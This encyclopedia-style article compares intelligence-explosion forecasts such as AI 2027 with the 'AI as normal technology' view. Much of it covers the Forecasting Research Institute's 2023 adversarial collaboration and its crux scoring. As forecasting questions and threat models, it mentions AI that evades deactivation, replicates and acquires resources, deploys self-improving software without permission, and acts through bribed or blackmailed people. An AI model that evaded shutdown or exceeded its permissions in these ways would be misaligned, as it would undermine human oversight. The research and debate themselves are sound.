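# Structured exchanges between intelligence explosion proponents and normal-technology skeptics, 2023 to 2026

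## The two camps and how their disagreement can be measured

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that would follow once AI systems take over the work of improving AI. People who think one may come soon expect years of progress to fit into months. Their main opponents expect AI to change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, named this position "AI as normal technology." Since 2023, members of the two camps have engaged with each other through forecasting studies, written dialogues, podcasts, workshops and one co-written essay.

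The two expectations lead to different advice. In September 2026, neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in urging governments to act before an intelligence explosion begins, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

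### The intelligence explosion argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the phrase in the 1960s, reasoning that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Sixty years later Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) recalled the prediction in a report that AI companies were close to automating their own research. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors give the current version of the argument in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. It goes like this:

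1. Only thousands of people do research at the frontier of AI, and AI systems already do part of their work. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, against 1 percent five months earlier.
2. A company can copy an AI system and run the copies side by side. Full automation could therefore add the equivalent of millions of researchers.
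3. This workforce builds better AI systems, which are better researchers in their turn, so the effective workforce grows again.

Each improvement in the loop adds research capacity but also makes the next one harder to find. If capacity grows faster than difficulty, progress accelerates; if not, automation gives a boost that fades. The research groups Epoch AI and Forethought have argued over the mathematics of this balance. Hinton and his co-authors think that preliminary evidence points to acceleration. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they also concede that scarce hardware, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could stop the process.

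Anthropic's 26 percent is the company's own figure, and it is weaker evidence for the loop than it looks. If 26 percent of the work took no time and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The argument holds only if automation is nearly complete, because otherwise the remaining human tasks limit the pace.

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, presents the argument as a dated story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds successive generations of AI and uses each to speed up research on the next. *AI 2027* measures this speedup with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI yields as much algorithmic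 progress as a week and a half without it.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, strong at well-specified coding, weak at long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a coder better than any human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, with most human staff no longer useful | 10 |
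| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 |

By December 2027 OpenBrain has an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

AI 2027 includes limits on how much AI speeds up research. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each running 30 times faster than a person, but its algorithmic progress is only four times faster because experiments still need chips and extra coding labour has diminishing returns. The multiplier also excludes growth in computing power, which supplies about half of AI progress, so the tenfold multiplier of June 2027 makes overall progress only about five times faster. Faster research doesn't remove hard limits either. If human researchers would have reached them in five to ten years, researchers working 100 times faster would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

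AI 2027 bases its March 2027 starting point on a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR had found that the length of coding task AI could handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. AI 2027 projects that if the doubling kept getting faster, AI would by March 2027 succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person years. For each later stage, it estimates how long humans alone would need and then shortens the estimate to account for AI's help. It says the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold five times slower or five times faster.

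The title *AI 2027* is easy to misread because 2027 was the authors' most likely single year, and their medians (the date by which a person thinks an event as likely as not to have happened) were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the dates had roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that this median had moved later by the time they published. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against a Chinese rival, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to be safe. Lifland admits that the company has too little time in the second ending to be confident its AI is safe, and that the team tried and failed to write a realistic ending with more time.

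### The normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute two weeks after *AI 2027*. They did not write it as a reply; a symposium determined the publication date. Their definition of "normal" includes technologies as transformative as electricity.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates stages that people tend to lump together as AI progress. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn them into applications. Individuals and firms then decide whether to adopt those applications. Adoption spreads through the economy in a process called diffusion, which can require new habits, new ways of organising work and new laws. In slides for a World Bank talk of the same title, Narayanan traces one example from a language model to an AI code editor, then to individuals who make simple apps with it,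 and finally to extreme personalisation of software.

Skeptics claim that a jump at the first stage does not carry through to the last, and their evidence is mostly historical. According to the economic historian Paul David, electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they had rebuilt their factories around the production line. An example about safety is a sepsis prediction tool made by the hospital software company Epic, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to identify sepsis by its treatment.

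Narayanan and Kapoor also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars went through a similar loop of better technology and better data, but it took more than two decades because they couldn't safely make millions of mistakes on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can sometimes do and what it does reliably the capability-reliability gap. Even where mistakes do little harm, people may use AI only a little. A survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

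All these cases concern what happens after a method exists. In *AI 2027* the explosion happens earlier, inside one company. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself and uses it for its own research, with no hospital, regulator or factory owner in between. The history of electrification therefore provides little evidence about whether that feedback loop is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less accept this. They write that their case for slow impact holds even if methods could progress arbitrarily fast, because they think both benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI.

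They write only briefly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones still. They allow that it may be possible, but expect a gradual rise in automation rather than a singular moment. In a September 2025 follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that an AI system cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design. In a footnote there, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement comes about.

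### Four separate disagreements

Commentators have looked for a middle position between the two texts. In a follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they think this is hard because each text is a coherent worldview and mixing them risks inconsistency. If they are wrong, they expect to be entirely wrong. But they also say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. These two claims are difficult to reconcile, and the second fits how people actually divide.

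People can disagree about when very capable AI will arrive, whether AI will speed up its own development, how fast the economy will then grow, and how likely a catastrophe is. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Derek Thompson, a journalist, accepts that AI is changing the labour market slowly but still thinks its dangers call for extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan reject his conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, but they grant that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which makes his two views compatible.

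Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked together at Epoch AI, combine the answers in another way. They doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion but expect explosive economic growth once AI can do most human work. These views are compatible if growth has more than one source. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two feedback loops. In the technological loop, advances in one field of research help other fields advance. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, so someone can expect little from the technological loop and still expect explosive growth through the economic one. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other sectors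 produces a singularity, in the economists' sense of growth that becomes infinite in finite time, within six years. They call the simulation simple, and the six-year figure depends on the recent AI trends they fitted it to.

*AI 2027* also treats research and the wider economy separately. It places the intelligence explosion in 2027 and an "industrial explosion", in which robots build more robots, in 2028.

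### What makes an exchange structured

Much of the argument between the camps has taken place in essays and replies. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander disputes six theses of Narayanan and Kapoor. Two concern pace (slow diffusion and speed limits on AI progress), one is that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and three concern risk and how to prepare for it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he mostly talked past them. Recursive self-improvement was a crux for Alexander, meaning a question whose answer would change his mind about the larger dispute, but not for them. They declined to go through his points and instead offered moderated conversations, of which they had held eight to ten in a year. They found that in live conversation each side could ask what the other meant, and could ask stupid questions because the conversation was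 edited before publication.

An exchange is structured to the extent that the participants agree on the questions, state probabilities, name their cruxes or sign a joint text. Few exchanges meet all four criteria. A forecasting tournament is strong on questions and probabilities, while a joint text, such as the 2025 joint essay from the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams, may contain no probabilities.

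An exchange can narrow a disagreement without anyone changing camp. Four signs show that it has:

- A forecast moved. Someone gives a different probability or date after the exchange. This is the easiest sign to count and also easy to misread, because a new AI model may have come out in the meantime and done the persuading.
- The participants agreed on a crux, which has to be a crux for both. Self-improvement fails this for Alexander and Narayanan, although the footnote suggests that it matters more to Narayanan's side than the main text allows.
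- They settled a definition. The forecasting site Metaculus had a question on "human-machine intelligence parity", and forecasters gave it 95 percent by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor were unimpressed, because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The two camps could both accept that 95 percent and disagree about everything that mattered to them.
- They agreed on a test, meaning an observation that both sides accept beforehand as telling between their views. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform a field. They regard such capabilities as necessary for large effects and not always sufficient, so an opponent who wants to use the results as a test would have to settle that with them first.

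### Odds and bits

Odds measure how far a forecast has moved, or how far apart two forecasters are, better than percentage points do. Forecasts of 41 and 50 percent are nine points apart, and so are forecasts of 1 and 10 percent, but in the second pair one forecaster thinks the event is ten times as likely as the other does. A probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, and the gap between two forecasts is the larger odds divided by the smaller.

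Suppose one person gives an intelligence explosion a 25 percent probability and another gives it 50 percent. The first person's odds are 25 to 75, or 1:3, and the second's are 1:1, so they differ by a factor of 3. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio gives the difference in bits, and log₂ 3 is about 1.6.

| Two forecasts | As odds | Ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% and 50% | 41:59 and 1:1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
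| 25% and 50% | 1:3 and 1:1 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 1% and 10% | 1:99 and 1:9 | 11 | 3.5 |

A bit is a unit of evidence. By Bayes' rule, a person's odds on a hypothesis after an observation equal their odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. An observation twice as likely if the hypothesis is true provides one bit and doubles the odds. The person at 25 percent would move to 50 percent after seeing something three times as likely in a world headed for an intelligence explosion as in one that is not.

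The other person sees the same observation, though. If both agree that it is worth a factor of 3, the one at 50 percent moves to 75, and the ratio between their odds is still 3. The ratio stays at 3 however much evidence arrives, as long as they interpret all of it the same way. It takes evidence worth a factor of 100 to bring them to about 97 and 99 percent, which for most purposes is agreement. The gap in bits closes only when one person learns something the other already knew, or when one of them changes their mind about what the evidence means. An exchange can do both. Waiting for the next AI model does neither by itself, and can narrow the gap only if the two interpret that model differently.

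The calculation works only for two probabilities of the same event by the same date. Forecasters who give only medians, say 2030 and 2045, must each give a probability for the same year before anyone can compare their views in bits. Some participants give no probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome and write that they have not tried to quantify probabilities, so nobody can calculate how many bits separate their forecast from the one in *AI 2027*.

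## The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity such as nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI. Some participants specialised in these threats. Others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments but usually do not specialise in the subject. The institute had them work together and rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments, but the median AI expert still finished with a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38 percent. Experts worried more than superforecasters about every threat, but the two groups disagreed most about AI. The gap was puzzling because they often agreed about what AI would do in the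 near future.

Some readers blamed the tournament. Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, suspected that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he was unprepared to argue with smart people who thought recent AI advances were mostly hype, because he had forgotten that such people still existed.

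If these critics were right, a smaller group with more time and better advocates should have converged. The institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find what divides them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

Participants in the study forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that leaves world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. An intelligence explosion is only one route to such a catastrophe. Someone could expect an intelligence explosion and still forecast a low probability of catastrophe, because people might keep control of the AI. A "skeptic" here is therefore someone who doubts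 that AI will destroy humanity this century, and may or may not hold the normal-technology view. The institute asked directly about the acceleration of AI research only in 2025, in a study with METR.

### Who took part and what they did

The organisers recruited eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, from the 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent and had explained their forecasts well. For the "concerned" group, the organisers wanted eleven people who put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent and could explain why. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and among generalists at research organisations such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch AI.

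This recruitment widened the gap before discussion began. The median concerned participant started at 25 percent and the median skeptic at 0.10 percent, a difference of 8.4 bits, compared with 3 bits between the experts and superforecasters of 2022. The study can show how people at the two extremes reason, but not how many people hold those views.

The institute asked participants to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks and paid them by the hour, up to ten hours a week. Skeptics worked a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the concerned group. Part of the difference came from skeptics reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on why AI could make this century decisive, and from most of them attending three question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

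Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum, where moderators opened threads on points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with a member of the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Participants and organisers produced about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. The organisers then chose four for more careful forecasts, taking about an hour each.

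### How far the forecasts moved

By the end, the concerned group's median forecast had fallen from 25 to 20 percent and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The gap in log odds shrank from 8.4 bits to 7.7. This small change should not all be attributed to the discussions.

Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, regulators were reacting, and leading figures in AI had signed a public statement on extinction risk. One of the three went from 60 to 30 percent, the largest drop in the study. Only two gave reasons that came from the debate itself. One put more weight, after the discussions and the short forecasts, on futures in which AI takes control without killing everyone. The other had found evidence that other human species fared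 better after *Homo sapiens* arrived than the participant had assumed.

Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. Some of their reasons had little to do with AI. One skeptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher. Another realized that any events in the next seven years that changed their forecast would almost certainly raise it. Since a forecaster who expects to raise a forecast later ought to raise it now, this skeptic multiplied theirs by ten, to one in ten million.

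Small movement is common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34 percent said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not and 41 percent called the matter complicated. Those scholars could often point to studies they had run with their opponents, while the 2023 participants had little new evidence to share because the event they argued about lies decades ahead.

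### How the institute scored a crux

The institute scored each potential crux by how much a person expected to learn from the answer, whichever way it turned out. Rosenberg and colleagues call this the value of information. It depends on how likely an event is as well as how much the event would change the person's mind. If an AI killed 100,000 people, it would alarm almost anyone, but a person who is sure this won't happen by 2030 doesn't expect to learn anything from waiting.

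One of the 2023 questions was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. The calculation for a concerned participant, whom the institute gave the alias Yael, goes like this:

1. Yael puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 22.9 percent.
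2. Yael gives a 31.5 percent chance that evaluators will find these abilities.
3. If they do, Yael's forecast of catastrophe would rise to 30.5 percent.
4. The organisers worked out the forecast for the other case, because the two cases must average to the original number. It is (22.9 − 0.315 × 30.5) ÷ 0.685, or 19.4 percent.
5. Each move, from 22.9 to 30.5 and from 22.9 to 19.4, receives a size, and the score is the average of the two sizes, weighted by 31.5 and 68.5 percent.

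The size of a move comes from the log score, a standard way to grade forecasts that takes the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what actually happened. If a forecast moves from p to q, the expected gain in log score, for someone who now believes q, is

q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With logarithms to base 10, Yael's move up has a size of 0.0066 and the move down 0.0016, and the weighted average is 0.0032. The institute compares this average with the most anyone in Yael's position could learn, which is the value of an infallible oracle who told Yael whether the catastrophe will happen. That value is 0.234. The METR question provides 1.35 percent of it, and was still among the most informative questions for the concerned group.

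For two people the institute computes a second score, the value of discrimination, which measures how much closer together they can expect to be once they know the answer. For example, a skeptic with the alias Blake starts at 0.20 percent and gives the METR finding a 15 percent chance. Blake would go to 0.22 percent if it happens and 0.196 percent if it doesn't. The gap between Blake and Yael is now 22.7 percentage points. It would widen to 30.3 points if the finding happens, because Yael would react strongly and Blake hardly at all, and narrow to 19.2 points if it doesn't. The institute combines their probabilities for the finding by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2 percent.

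Weighting the two gaps by that probability gives about 21.7 points, so they can expect to end up roughly one point closer. The institute measures the gap with log scores instead, and on that measure the question closes 5.35 percent of the disagreement. In bits the reduction is smaller still, with the expected gap falling from 7.2 to 7.1.

### The strongest cruxes

The METR question, in its ten-minute or one-hour version, was expected to reduce disagreement the most in 49 of the 121 possible pairings of the eleven concerned participants with the eleven skeptics. No other question came first for more than seven pairs. Some pairs expected a much larger reduction from it than Blake and Yael, the median pair. For the skeptic Flint and the concerned participant Riley, it was expected to close 23 percent of the gap.

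The table gives median forecasts for some of the questions, all about events by 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
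| The computing power needed for a top result in a major AI field falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 32% / 23.1% | 2% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
| An AI, unasked, writes software that is better at writing AI software and deploys it without permission | 10% | 30% / 20.7% | 2% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
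| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5 percent or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| US growth averages at least 4 percent a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The median skeptic would become ten times as worried if METR found those abilities, but gave this a 1 percent chance. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the concerned participants becoming slightly less worried if METR does not find them by 2030. The concerned participants would have reacted differently to a positive finding. Xander would have raised their estimate of the risk by ten percentage points, because dangerous AI would be closer than expected. Zoe would have worried slightly less, because catching such behaviour by 2030 would show that evaluators were doing their job.

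The second and third rows come closest to an intelligence explosion. Both groups thought a hundredfold fall in computing cost within a month would be a sign that AI was improving itself, since people alone seemed unlikely to achieve it. This question also brought the groups closer together. They agreed that the event would be bad news, but their odds for it differed by a factor of 9, or about 3 bits. They disagreed much more about catastrophe, so something other than self-improvement must account for the rest of that disagreement.

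One question was about the opinions of alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Knowing the answer would widen the disagreement by about 10 percent for the median pair of participants. The concerned participants would shift their views in the same direction as the researchers, while the median skeptic would ignore them. One skeptic explained that since these researchers did not convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

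The two groups also disagreed about economic growth. Participants forecast the probability that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year up to 2070. The median was 43 percent in the concerned group and 2 percent among the skeptics, and the lowest concerned forecast (15 percent) was above the highest skeptic one (11.2 percent). For the concerned group this was the most informative question in the study, but participants disagreed about whether such growth would make catastrophe more likely. Ten thought it would, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Growth on that scale might mean that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, or that people have learned to control powerful AI.

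A question about 4 percent annual economic growth in the United States had no informational value for the median person in either group. Many participants did not find that rate surprising, and one recalled that the country had reached it in the late 1990s. The same was true of five other questions, including whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release and whether AI would write published review articles and popular apps on its own.

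### Four explanations of the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations of why the groups disagreed. Their critics had favoured the explanation that the two sides had not engaged with each other properly. At the end of the project, each participant listed the best arguments for both sides, and the lists matched well. Concerned participants correctly reported that skeptics think killing everyone is hard, that extinction needs many things to go wrong, and that the arguments for it are mostly theoretical. Skeptics correctly reported the arguments about the speed of progress, the difficulty of alignment, and instrumental convergence, which is the idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to AI systems with very different goals.

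The report calls this moderate evidence against the explanation in one place and strong evidence in its conclusion. Moderate seems right, because a person can list an opponent's three best arguments without having thought through why anyone finds them compelling, and the report allows for a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer. Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them. The median concerned participant worked 31 hours, well under half as long as the median skeptic.

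Different expectations about the years up to 2030 explained little of the disagreement. For the typical participant, even the most informative question was only 5 percent (concerned) or 10 percent (skeptics) as informative as consulting an oracle would be. This is partly because a person's current forecast must equal the average of their possible later forecasts. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent therefore cannot consistently give more than a 10 percent chance of later moving above 1 percent. The participants also forecast one event at a time, so the study doesn't show how they would react if several surprising events happened together.

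The two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer horizons. The organisers asked about the next thousand years and, at a participant's suggestion, about a wider set of bad outcomes: human extinction caused by AI misuse, AI intentions or accident; a halving of the population; and a collapse of human well-being caused by misuse or by the AI systems themselves.

| Forecast | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap in bits |
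|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end of the project | 20% | 0.12% | 7.7 |
| AI kills more than 60 percent of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 5.5 |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 2.7 |
| Any of them within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 0.6 |

Much of the gap depends on what counts as a disaster. Counting lesser disasters narrows it by about 5 bits without changing the date, and extending the date to 3023 narrows it by another 2. The two groups nearly agree in the last row, but they still disagree about timing. The concerned participants put nearly all of their probability before 2100, while the skeptics gave 12 percent to the following century and 20 percent to the eight centuries after that. With such different timelines, the two groups would not want the same policies now.

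Both groups thought AI would probably become highly capable by 2100. The skeptics' median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by then was 90 percent, and the concerned group's was 88 percent. But the skeptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. Three skeptics answered "never".

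The organisers later called three skeptics to ask how both forecasts could be true, and reread the written explanations. Skeptics expected the last few percent of tasks to take a long time to automate, as they have with self-driving cars. They thought physical skills would lag behind cognitive ones, and that an AI needs physical skills to control resources. They also gave a 20 percent chance, compared with the concerned group's 4 percent, that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. Narayanan and Kapoor made similar arguments about diffusion and reliability two years later. Concerned participants argued that human-level AI would quickly speed up further AI progress, and that an AI without robots could act through computer systems or through people it had bribed or blackmailed.

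The fourth explanation was that the groups' worldviews differ on more than AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that humanity, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades. The concerned thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves. Teshi, a concerned participant, said that skeptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and get a small chance of extinction, while the concerned multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive and get a small chance of survival.

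The forecasts give some support to this account. For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Superforecasters' opinions mattered most to the skeptics, while alignment researchers' opinions mattered most to the concerned group and not at all to the median skeptic. Rosenberg and colleagues see this as more than loyalty, since people whose judgment you trust have probably seen something that would persuade you too if they change their minds. But they can't say where the differences in trust come from. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters and all of the concerned participants were domain experts, so the study cannot separate the effect of people's opinions about AI from that of their training or colleagues.

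### Objections to the study

With eleven people on each side, one unusual participant can change a median. The organisers checked for this with a bootstrap, resampling the participants thousands of times and ranking the questions again each time. For the concerned group, the questions about growth and alignment researchers stayed near the top. For the skeptics, the question about superforecasters' opinions ranked first in most of the samples, and much of the ranking below it was noise.

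A more serious weakness is that every crux score depends on conditional forecasts, and nobody knows whether people can accurately predict what they would believe if something happened. Two results in the study give reason for doubt. The first comes from a question about two deadly AI incidents of growing size. Concerned participants' median forecast of catastrophe after such incidents was 37 percent when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17 percent when they spent an hour, so the same incidents went from raising their forecast to lowering it. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. Second, concerned participants mostly did not expect new policies to change their forecasts by much, but several changed their forecasts during those same eight weeks because policymakers had started to take AI seriously. The study reports both problems.

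Readers objected to the wording of the questions. One thought extinction was perhaps one-fifth as likely as other extremely bad outcomes and found the focus on it misleading. The question about the death of 60 percent of humanity partly addresses this objection, because the gap there is smaller but still above 5 bits. The same reader could not tell whether people count as "displaced" if they hand decisions to AI advisers that faithfully represent them. The study leaves this unclear, which weakens the comparison of 2045 with 2450.

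Another objection was that the most important crux was ambiguous. To "evade deactivation" could mean that an AI pays for copies of itself with several cloud providers, so that another copy takes over when one goes down, or that it breaks into secure private computing clusters, which is far harder. The resolution rules leave the standard to the evaluators, and a panel of experts settles conflicts between them. James, one of the skeptics, had already complained that the question could resolve as yes on very weak versions of the three abilities. If it does, the groups may end up arguing about what METR found instead of converging as expected.

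The study was later peer-reviewed and published in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The first version's subtitle referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, while the new one refers only to its limits.

### How accurate the tournament's AI forecasts were

Most of the 2023 questions will not resolve until 2030, but some AI forecasts from the 2022 tournament can already be checked. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

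The institute published a report on the tournament's near-term accuracy that September. Superforecasters had put the probability of AI winning a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and experts had put it at 8.6 percent. The experts' figure was 3.7 times as high, a difference of 1.9 bits. Across this question and three standard tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the results AI achieved an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more.

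Those bits concern the speed of AI progress, and the 2023 forecasts suggest that they would do little to move a skeptic on catastrophe. The skeptics of 2023 were not especially pessimistic about what AI could do by 2030. They gave a 70 percent chance that AI would reliably write 10,000 lines of code without a bug, while the concerned group gave 65. They gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' most famous open problems, twice the concerned group's figure. The organisers also asked for forecasts of catastrophe with and without each success. The median skeptic gave 0.12 percent whether or not AI could write the code, and 0.12 percent if AI solved the mathematics problem compared with 0.10 percent if it did not.

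## Clancy and Besiroglu on explosive economic growth, 2023

In the spring of 2023, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated in a shared document nearly the same question that was then dividing the institute's participants, whether world output would ever grow by more than 15 percent in a year. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded the institute's study. Besiroglu was associate director of Epoch AI. They wrote for a few months, as Clancy recounts in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, and the magazine *Asterisk* published their dialogue in June 2023 as *The Great Inflection?*.

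### The definition and the two forecasts

Besiroglu defined explosive growth as growth at ten or more times the average annual rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Output per person in the United States grew by about 2 percent a year over that century, so the threshold is about 20 percent. Ten years of 20 percent growth would multiply output by 6.2, which would take 92 years at 2 percent. Clancy remarked that people once went from covered wagons to rockets in ninety years.

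Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether AI that can do most or all of the tasks people now do, including running companies and designing experiments, would cause explosive growth. Besiroglu thought there was about an 80 percent chance of such AI this century and, if it arrives, a 65 percent chance of explosive growth. Clancy put the second probability at 10 to 20 percent, mostly for growth near the lower end of the definition. He expected AI to speed up growth, but by less than that. In log-odds, their estimates were 2.9 to 4.1 bits apart, about half the gap between the two groups on catastrophe.

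### More workers, more ideas

Besiroglu's argument starts from an observation by the economist Paul Romer. An idea does not run out when more people use it. Any number of people can use the chain rule in calculus, while an office gets crowded. The rest follows from that:

1. If an economy doubles its workers and its machines, it can set up a copy of everything it already does, so its output doubles.
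2. It now also has twice as many people looking for ideas, and everyone can use what they find. If the extra ideas make everyone 10 percent more productive, output rises 2.2-fold.
3. For most of history, extra output fed a larger population, which found more ideas. On one reading of the data, which Besiroglu admits are unreliable, population and output sped up together.
4. Populations can grow by only a few percent a year, however rich people become. Besiroglu thinks this is why growth stayed near 2 percent in the twentieth century.
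5. Companies can build AI workers as fast as they can build chips. Output could then buy more workers again, and growth would speed up.

This would also explain why electricity and computers did not accelerate growth, since neither could replace human labour in general. Besiroglu cited as precedents the accelerations after the invention of farming and after the Industrial Revolution, and the double-digit growth of China, South Korea and other Asian economies as they caught up. Clancy accepted the precedents, but pointed out that few people attribute any of them to a sudden influx of intelligence.

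### How one slow task limits the whole

Clancy answered with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which an invention requires many different tasks, all of them essential.

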